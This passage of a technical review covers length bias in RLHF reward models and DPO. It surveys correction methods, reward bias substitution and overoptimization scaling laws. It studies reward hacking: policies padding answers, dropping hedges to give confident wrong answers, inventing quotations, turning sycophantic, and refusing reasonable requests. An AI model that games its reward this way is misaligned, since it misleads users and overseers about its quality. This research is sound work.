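A linear correction fits such a curve poorly. Suppose the bias adds 1 point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that, and the developer subtracts 0.005 points per token. A 100-token answer keeps 0.5 points of the bias, while a 300-token answer ends up with a net penalty of 0.5 points, even though the bias raised both scores by the same amount.

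Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire the bias.
2. They train a small network to predict that model's scores from the length of the answer alone. Since the network has no other information, its predictions trace the length trend, whatever its shape.
3. They continue training the reward model on the comparisons, with an added loss equal to the absolute correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns every eight steps, so the fitted curve keeps up with the changing bias.

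The table gives results for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B and tested on dialogue data. The last column is calculated from the other two and the share of test pairs in which people preferred the longer answer (58%).

| | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
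| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

FiMi-RM scored the longer answer higher about as often as people preferred it, so it no longer exaggerated the labels' bias toward length. Any bias in the labels would remain. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 69.8% compared with 70.1% for the ordinary reward model. When each reward model picked the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate against the supervised model was 72.6% with FiMi-RM and 68.3% with the ordinary reward model.

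Huang and colleagues remove a fitted curve without training anything. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r\*(x, y) + b(length of y)

To estimate b at a given length, they fit a straight line through already scored answers of similar length, giving more weight to the closest ones. They then repeat the fit with less weight on outliers. Together, these local fits form a smooth curve, which they subtract from the scores.

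For example, an answer of 1,600 characters might score 5.0 and one of 600 characters 4.4. If answers of those lengths typically score 4.6 and 3.7, the corrected scores are 0.4 and 0.7, so the shorter answer now scores higher. The procedure takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on a single processor, and a few hundred answers can be enough to fit the curve.

The fitted curve equals the length bias only if answers of every length have the same true reward on average, a strong assumption that Huang and colleagues state openly. If longer answers in the data are better on average, the method wrongly subtracts that advantage from their reward.

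On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the calibration reduced the average correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02. Combining it with a length penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across the 33 models, and at worst accuracy fell by about 1 point. The method reversed few preferences in models with little length bias and many in models with a strong bias, whereas a fixed penalty does not reliably adjust to the amount of bias.

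### Removing a direction from the internal representation

The probe method in *One Bias After Another* works inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues found that recent reward models tend to give a correct solution a lower score when it is padded, so a correction must be able to counter a bias either for or against length.

They start with pairs of correct solutions to the same school mathematics problem, one concise and one verbose. For each solution, they record the vector h that the reward model computes just before its final layer. Subtracting the average vector of the concise solutions from that of the verbose ones, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then remove this direction from the vector of every answer they score:

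h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the final layer computes the reward as w · h, the corrected reward is

w · h − (p · h)(w · p)

The factor p · h measures how verbose the answer appears in the reward model's representation, and w · p is the change in reward per unit of that verbosity. The direction of the bias doesn't have to be specified in advance, because the correction depends on the sign of w · p. If w · p is negative, meaning the model penalizes verbosity, the correction raises the scores of verbose answers.

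The table shows how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
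| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

For the 8B Qwen model, the gap between concise and padded solutions shrank from 13.9 points to 3.1. The drop for DeBERTa is also a success, because its 83.7% reflected only its bias toward long answers. The Llama-based Skywork model barely improved. Average accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

A single direction doesn't always hold all the information about length. After Fein and colleagues removed one direction from the AllenAI model, a simple classifier could no longer tell verbose solutions from concise ones. In the smallest Skywork model, the classifier still did much better than chance.

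They also compared their method with Huang and colleagues' calibration by having each corrected reward model choose among 64 answers to the same prompt. Across different prompts, the calibration reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But among answers to the same prompt, the average magnitude of the correlation was 0.10 before calibration and 0.12 afterwards, and the correlation became negative for four of the five models. A trend fitted across all prompts partly reflects the difference between essay requests and trivial questions, so subtracting it penalises length too heavily among answers to a single essay request.

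With the probe, the correlation within prompts was 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate of the chosen answers averaged 51.1%, compared with 49.7% with the calibration. These modest gains required a new probe, which Fein and colleagues built from the longest and shortest answers to 293 general prompts instead of reusing the one from the mathematics problems. These answers probably differ in content as well as padding, so removing the probe's direction may also reduce the reward for useful detail. They did not train a policy on the corrected rewards, so it is unclear how well the correction would work when training can lead a policy to new ways of raising its score.

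### The same content at different lengths

Training on pairs with the same content but different lengths comes closest to the actual aim. Kim and colleagues used their rewritten answers to find that nearly half of the pairs they examined were length-biased. They then trained on the rewrites.

Suppose the reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, but scores B above A′, a rewrite of A at B's length. The researchers add a comparison that marks B as better than A′, and another that marks A as better than A″, a version of A with the same length but worse content. The first comparison trains the model to disregard length when scoring, and the second makes its scores depend on content. The final set had 412,286 comparisons.

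Kim and colleagues' labels depend on the assumption that the reward model's preference between answers of equal length reflects their content. Even if the rewrite keeps all of A's content, this assumption could fail because the reward model may have other biases, such as one toward confident phrasing.

Retraining the reward model still had a large effect on the policy. After PPO with the original three-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 chat model was 19.0%. With the retrained reward model, it was 37.2%, and the average answer length fell from 2,048 to 1,118. The win rate without length control also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%.

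The retrained reward model was only about as accurate as chance. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, and its average on RewardBench was 50.6%. The experiment shows how much damage a strong length bias can do, but it provides less evidence about how the method would work on a good reward model.

It is also hard to rewrite a 100-token answer as the 50-token answer that would otherwise have been written, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They instead sort existing answers into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions. This is stricter than removing a correlation, because the spread of the scores has to match as well as their average. But they acknowledge that matching the distributions is necessary but not sufficient for a reward that ignores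 length. In one variant, they apply the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which allows preferred answers to be longer overall.

### Questions that need long answers

Apart from the counterfactual pairs, these methods mostly treat any link between length and reward as an error. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right length depends on the question. They argue that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a fuller answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct one. A reward model that ignores length on both questions will misjudge answers to the first.

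Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two outputs and adds a third, g, which depends only on the prompt. The reward is

r_Q(x, y) + g(x) · r_L(x, y)

The model therefore keeps the length output and learns a weight for it on each prompt. A weight near zero gives ODIN's reward, and a large weight lets length affect the reward.

Bu and colleagues trained several versions of a reward model on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna-7B. The table also includes a model trained on data in which longer and shorter answers won equally often.

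| | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, shorter answer preferred | Errors, longer answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

ODIN and data balancing both reduced errors on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, but more than doubled errors on the other pairs. ALBM reduced the first kind of error by less, but avoided most of the increase in the second. It was the only correction that did not lower overall accuracy.

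After PPO, answers averaged 261 tokens with the ordinary reward model, 206 with ODIN and 228 with ALBM. When GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with the ordinary policy's, ALBM won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while ODIN won 28% and lost 31%. A bias toward longer answers can't explain ALBM's lead over the ordinary policy, whose answers were longer, but it may have contributed to ALBM's advantage over ODIN, whose answers were shorter.

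ALBM learns from the same labels that caused the problem. If raters prefer padded answers to open-ended questions, g will learn to reward padding on those questions. The test can't rule this out, because Bu and colleagues classified pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer, and people can prefer a longer answer for bad reasons. On forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and law, ALBM's reliance on length varied between topics much as people's did, which gives the method some support. Bu and colleagues also found that length hacking did not occur with every model and dataset, so a developer should check for it before correcting it.

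### Length growth in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct. Its reward is implicit in the policy, as one can see by solving the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty for r:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss,

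−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with this loss on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summary data. The trained policies wrote answers about twice as long, well beyond the length of most training examples, and a smaller β made the answers even longer.

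A simplified example shows how a slight tilt toward longer answers can greatly increase their average length. Suppose the reference model stops after each sentence with probability 1/4, so its answers average four sentences. The preferred answer in a training pair has five sentences and the rejected one has four. If the policy lowers its chance of stopping to 1/8, the difference in log-probability between the two answers grows by only log((7/8) / (3/4)), or 0.15 nats, but the policy's own answers now average eight sentences. The loss compares only the stored answers, so it doesn't directly measure how long the policy's new answers have become.

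Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the stored answers. On the policy's own answers, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance. They conclude that the policy exploits the implicit reward outside the range of the training data, much as a PPO policy exploits a reward model.

Part of that figure probably arises because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. On the policy's own output, the average log ratio is positive because it is a KL divergence. With an average of 0.05 nats per token and β = 0.1, a 100-token answer would have an implicit reward of 0.5 and a 200-token answer 1.0, even if the policy had learned no preference for length. The doubling of answer length does not depend on this calculation.

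To control the growth, Park and colleagues put a linear length penalty of α per token into the RLHF objective. Solving for r with this penalty included gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) + α|y|

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The quantity inside σ in the DPO loss therefore gains the term

α(|y_w| − |y_l|)

The plus sign makes the length term larger when the preferred answer is longer. Length then accounts for part of the preference in the loss, so the policy learns less from that pair and more from pairs where people chose the shorter answer. At the start of training, both log ratios are zero, and ordinary DPO gives every pair a gradient weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer has a weight of σ(−1), or 0.27, while one whose preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.73.

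In the dialogue task, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked there, while length and KL divergence kept rising. With the length term, the win rate improved throughout two epochs and ended higher. The answers were almost half as long, and the KL divergence was less than 40% as large.

Raising β also shortens answers, but it limits every other change. At similar average lengths, policies with a small β and the length term had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries than policies with a large β alone. At the same β, the length term made no significant difference to the win rate. This is still a good result because GPT-4, the judge, tends to rate longer answers higher.

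Huang and colleagues later also corrected the labels that DPO learns from. They took an existing collection of about 60,000 instructions, each with five answers sampled from the model to be trained, then scored the answers and trained on the best and worst of each five. Calibrating the scores before choosing these pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points with a Llama 3 model and about 7 with a Gemma 2 model. A fixed length penalty also worked well in this test.

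Zhao and colleagues used their reward models to relabel 8,000 existing pairs for DPO training. Using FiMi-RM instead of the ordinary reward model cut the Qwen policy's answers from 254 to 174 tokens and raised its length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. But when FiMi-RM was used to pick the best of eight answers, the chosen answers averaged 125 tokens. Better labels may therefore not fully remove DPO's own tendency towards longer answers.

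Other methods change the loss. As Zhao and colleagues describe them, SamPO normalises the log ratios per token, so that long answers no longer get larger rewards just because the sum has more terms. SimPO also normalises for length but drops the reference model, which removes the constraint that the rest of the DPO derivation relies on.

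## When a length penalty causes other faults

Developers who penalise length usually check afterwards that the answers are shorter and that a benchmark score has held up. A policy can pass both checks and still have become worse in a way that neither measures. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how correcting the reward for one feature, such as length, can push training towards another feature that the reward model also favours.

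Besides length, reward models favour traits that tend to vary with it, such as confident wording and agreement with the user. A length penalty doesn't remove the reward for these traits. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. "Often not, but it depends on the tablets, so ask a pharmacist" takes more tokens than "Yes, that's fine." If the reward model also rewards a confident tone, both it and the penalty favour the dangerous second answer.

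Image classifiers have a similar problem. In work that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) found that when they stopped classifiers from relying on one misleading cue, the classifiers relied more on another.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To test for substitution in a language model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The reward for an answer of n tokens was

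r(x, y) − λ · n / 100

where r is the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds, for 12 runs in total. Each run lasted 600 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.02 and answers capped at 256 tokens.

The larger penalty, λ = 8, took 8 points off an answer's score for an extra 100 tokens. This is strong because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a 3-point lead already gives an answer a 95% chance of being preferred.

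The researchers then tested abilities that the penalty was not meant to affect. MMLU has multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. The model also stated how likely each of its TriviaQA answers was to be right. In a test of sycophancy, a user challenged the model's answers, and the researchers counted how often the model abandoned a correct one. The table shows averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

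| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
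| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

At λ = 8, answers were 17% shorter than without the penalty and MMLU accuracy was unchanged, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have missed both changes. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because the policy gave more wrong answers without lowering its stated confidence in them.

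Its confidence also became less informative. Given one right and one wrong answer, the chance that the right one had the higher stated confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Rescaling the confidence figures could not fix this, because it would not change their order.

The unpenalised control runs used the same model, reward model, prompts and algorithm. TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence stayed about where they had been before training, so the penalty must have caused the change. The control matters because ordinary RLHF can also make models overconfident, as Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. The runs here may have been too short for that effect to appear.

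At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence are in the same direction but are at or near the limit of what four seeds can detect. The size of the effect at λ = 8 is also uncertain. With 1,000 questions, sampling error should be only about ±3 points, so most of the width of the TriviaQA interval probably comes from differences between the seeds.

### Lost hedging as an explanation

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging. Models tend to give longer answers when they are unsure, because they add qualifications and elaboration. Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whatever their quality, and Fein and colleagues found that a reward model can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Dropping the hedges therefore shortens an answer and tends to raise its score.

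The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, because the researchers didn't count hedges or check whether the reward depended more on confidence after training. Lost hedging also explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, since removing "probably" from a correct answer doesn't make it wrong. TriviaQA answers are usually a name or a short phrase, so there was little to cut.

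Some of the fall could come from refusals, which the researchers did not count separately. They think this is unlikely because the grader compared each answer with the known correct one, but such a grader would also mark refusals as wrong. Still, it would be odd for a model to refuse more often while stating higher confidence.

The choice of reward model may also matter. In a separate test by Lamparth and colleagues on AlpacaEval instructions, this Skywork model's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length among answers to the same prompt. The unpenalised runs lengthened answers by just 12 tokens. The experiment therefore applied a strong penalty where there was little length bias to correct, and may have removed more useful words than it would have from a policy that padded its answers heavily.

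### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a reward correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted feature changed other than the one the correction targets.

| | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
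|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Quality stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They class the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution because they measure quality by TriviaQA accuracy. If they had used MMLU, measured quality would have stayed the same and the substitution would have looked harmless.

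Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one can still help, as seems to have happened with the GR³ discounts Li and colleagues tried. Or the correction may remove something readers value, such as useful detail, so that no strength improves on the original reward. Training at several strengths can show which cause applies.

A side effect can be a change in either direction, so the term covers more than the word "substitution" suggests. If a length penalty also made a policy less flattering, that would count as a success with a side effect, although most developers would be pleased with it.

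### Why a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish the outcomes

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by checking how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. This measures how the model scores those answers, but not how often a policy trained with it will write each kind of answer.

Suppose two developers use the same reward model, which gives 2 extra points for padding, and the same correction, which removes those points. One starts from reference model A and the other from reference model B. The last two columns show what share of each reference model's answers are of each kind.

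| | Original score | Corrected score | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded and correct | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| Brief and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Brief, confident and wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 40% |

With β = 1, the best policy under the original reward writes the padded answer 88% of the time in both cases. After the correction, all three answers have the same score, so the best policy matches the reference model. For A, average quality rises from 0.82 to 0.90. For B, it falls from 0.73 to 0.50 because the share of confident wrong answers rises from 10% to 40%.

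Both developers get identical results on a fixed test set, including the same accuracy and the same correlation with length. Knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help them tell the two cases apart, because the cases differ only in how often the policies write each answer. The developers can see the difference by sampling answers from the policies before and after the correction.

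Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model. Every statistic computed from the fixed test set is the same in all four, yet the outcomes are success, success with a side effect, harmful substitution and overcorrection. A good result on such a test therefore can't guarantee success, though it may still be informative. They cite experiments by Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), in which reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policies did after PPO.

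The proof assumes that the test answers don't come from the reference model. If they do, and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the best policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely writes, which often happens in reward hacking.

Their second theorem is that the trained policies' own answers are enough to identify the outcome if the developer measures true quality and every relevant unwanted feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the condition is hard to meet. A developer who measures length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out substitution only among those features, so the policy might still have started inventing quotations instead.

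This could realistically happen with the reward model in the Llama experiment. An audit by Zifan Wang and colleagues (2026), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that the model rewarded invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official, while a stronger language model acting as judge preferred answers without them. A policy could exploit these preferences, though it won't necessarily learn to.

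### Re-tests of two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the calibration by Huang and colleagues and the probe by Fein and colleagues on five reward models. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers written by a small Llama model, with and without each correction. The prompts were general instructions from AlpacaEval and school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

The AlpacaEval columns show the corrected model's length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected one, so a figure below 50% means the correction made the model's choices worse. The GSM8K columns show the share of chosen solutions that were correct.

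| Reward model | AlpacaEval, probe | AlpacaEval, calibration | GSM8K, uncorrected | GSM8K, probe | GSM8K, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4% | 50.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% | 48.7% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 51.7% | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 51.8% | 51.2% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |

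The calibration significantly worsened choices on AlpacaEval for two reward models, and the probe did so for one. Both corrections hurt the AllenAI model, which already slightly favoured shorter answers to the same prompt.

After calibration, the four recent reward models favoured shorter answers to the same AlpacaEval instruction, but all five models favoured longer solutions to the same GSM8K problem. This is probably because harder problems get longer solutions with lower scores. The curve of score against length, fitted across problems, then slopes downward, and subtracting it favours longer solutions to the same problem.

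These results are less favourable than those of Huang and colleagues, who reported improvements in all three of their settings. The differences are mostly small, though, and Lamparth and colleagues did not tune the strength of the calibration for each reward model. Fein and Lamparth also helped develop the probe method, so the comparison between the two corrections is not independent. Choosing among 64 answers only roughly approximates training. Nobody measured confidence or other features of the chosen answers, so the three declines could be either overcorrection or harmful substitution.

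### What earlier studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, most of them concerned at least partly with length. None reported enough to show that its correction worked without side effects.

Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works. Two of these are the re-tested corrections. Among the other three, Singhal and colleagues tried to balance the training data by length, which lowered their WebGPT reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. In another, Park and colleagues added a length term to DPO, which lowered the win rate for summaries from about 56% to 45% at β = 0.05. They called the difference insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant, although each setting had only one training run.

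Twelve works reported better policies or better chosen answers but did not measure enough other features, and the remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's own answers. Many of the twelve may be real successes, since the review shows only that evidence is missing. It also judges older work by a standard that the same paper introduced.

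### Other side effects of training for brevity

No independent group seems to have repeated the Llama experiment yet, but there is related evidence from other training runs. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PPO with a length penalty as a baseline for their own method. Lamparth and colleagues report that the penalised policies' win rates still declined late in training, and that the remaining fault was excessive caution, with the policies refusing reasonable requests. Refusals are short, so a length penalty does not discourage them. The evidence is a set of examples with no comparison to unpenalised training, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

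Shorter responses may also be more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after accounting for the model and the prompt. Disagreeing tactfully probably takes more words, so a length penalty could favour agreement. The Llama experiment found no significant change in how often the policy gave in to a user's challenge, but that is a different form of sycophancy.

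*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for side effects of shortening models' reasoning. The table shows some of its results for Qwen3-8B. L1 uses reinforcement learning to control reasoning length, and the DPO version learned from pairs in which the better answer was also shorter. The last column gives the average output length on the harmful requests.

| | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised | Tokens |
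|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 682 |
| L1 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 553 |
| Instruction to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 880 |
| DPO | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 648 |

L1 made the larger model less safe but better at recognising when a text did not contain the answer to a question. On the smaller DeepScaleR-1.5B, safety hardly changed, but the share of unanswerable questions the model recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%, while its outputs on them shrank from 1,125 to 395 tokens. This resembles lost hedging, since the model more often gave an answer when it should have said that there was none.

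Shorter output can't explain all of these changes, because the instruction to be concise made Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful requests longer but still less safe. The methods also differ in their training data and algorithms, so Zeng and colleagues can't attribute a difference to length alone. The damage can be small. Their DPO version cut reasoning length by 19.3% with slightly better accuracy on easier mathematics problems, although on two sets of competition problems its reasoning became longer and its accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

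Instructions to be brief can have side effects even without any training. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained about quality, the company ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it.

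## Constraint strength and helpfulness

A stronger KL penalty lowers the reward the policy can reach. Whether this makes the answers more or less helpful depends on how much of the lost reward reflected real quality. The judges who assess helpfulness also tend to favour long answers, so a policy trained with a weak penalty can win comparisons just because its answers are longer.

### Comparing policies at equal length

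In *ODIN*, Chen and colleagues dealt with the judges' length bias by training many policies with different settings and plotting each policy's score against its average answer length. The score came from comparisons with the supervised model:

win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / comparisons

A policy that wins 45% of comparisons, loses 35% and ties the rest scores 60. Chen and colleagues then compared the methods' Pareto fronts. A policy is on its method's front if no other policy from that method has both a higher score and shorter answers. Suppose one method's best policies score 60 at 200 tokens and 66 at 260, while another's score 63 and 67 at the same lengths. The second method scores higher at both lengths, and a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the difference.

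This comparison needs many training runs because two policies rarely have the same average length. Even when they do, one may pad easy answers and cut hard ones short while the other does neither.

The length-controlled win rate works with a single policy, and it can change which model comes out ahead. In the Gemma2-2B experiments by Fu and colleagues, the policy trained with the log-sigmoid reward won 53.8% of comparisons with the supervised model before the length correction and 47.6% after it. With min-max scaling, the figure fell from 70.9% to 67.0%. The correction only accounts for length, so if a judge also favours headings or a confident tone, those preferences still affect the corrected win rate.

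### How quality rises and falls with distance

Collecting human judgements throughout a training run is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used PPO to train a policy on a small model's scores, and used the large model to measure the true quality of the policy's answers.

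True quality first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that true quality followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where R is zero for the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. (The paper calls them α and β, but b is unrelated to the KL coefficient β.) The derivative is a − b − b log d, so quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

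The table shows two such curves with invented constants. In both, a is 0.6.

| KL divergence in nats | Quality, b = 0.20 | Quality, b = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| 55 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 1.86 |
| 225 | 0.88 | 1.69 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 1.22 |

With b = 0.20, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 nats and falls almost to its starting level by 400 nats. The policy has already made 87% of the possible gain by 16 nats, so stopping somewhat before the peak loses little quality. Lowering b by 10%, to 0.18, moves the peak to 106 nats and increases the maximum gain by a quarter.

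In the PPO experiments, *a* stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while *b* fell smoothly. The safe distance therefore depends heavily on how good the reward model is. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate why quality falls. Longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, but reinforcement learning can push the policy to lengths where this no longer holds. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, they saw policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

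These runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues also did runs in which they varied the penalty coefficient. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalised policies scored higher on the small reward model than the unpenalised ones, but their true quality was no higher. The penalty only made true quality settle earlier, at a point on the same curve, so its effect resembled early stopping. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

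*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports the first half of this pattern in newer models with 8 billion parameters: a larger coefficient let the policy reach the same training reward at a lower KL divergence. Given Gao and colleagues' result, the lower divergence doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

If the coefficient only determines where on the curve a run ends, raising it can improve or reduce quality. In the table's first curve, moving from 225 nats to 55 raises quality from 0.88 to 1.48, while moving from 16 to 4 lowers it from 1.29 to 0.92.

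### What later work changed

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven coefficients for each method, and measured quality by win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d did about as well. With weak constraints, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the data, so a developer who tested only the finished model would have missed the best one.

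Rafailov and colleagues' results on length suggest that a tight constraint may not prevent verbosity. Length alone predicted more of the variation in DPO's implicit reward for small models than for large ones, and more under a tight constraint than under a loose one. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or is held close to the reference model. Park and colleagues' length term didn't fix the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

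Gao and colleagues could not say exactly how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from counting. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The data contain no information about any other answer. Once K exceeds the second term, further divergence can't raise the limit.

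The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons adds about 0.7 nats, and going from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, adds about 6.2.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and much smaller models trained on its labels. Peak quality grew in proportion to √(log M). This relationship fitted the results closely in every setting, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest model.

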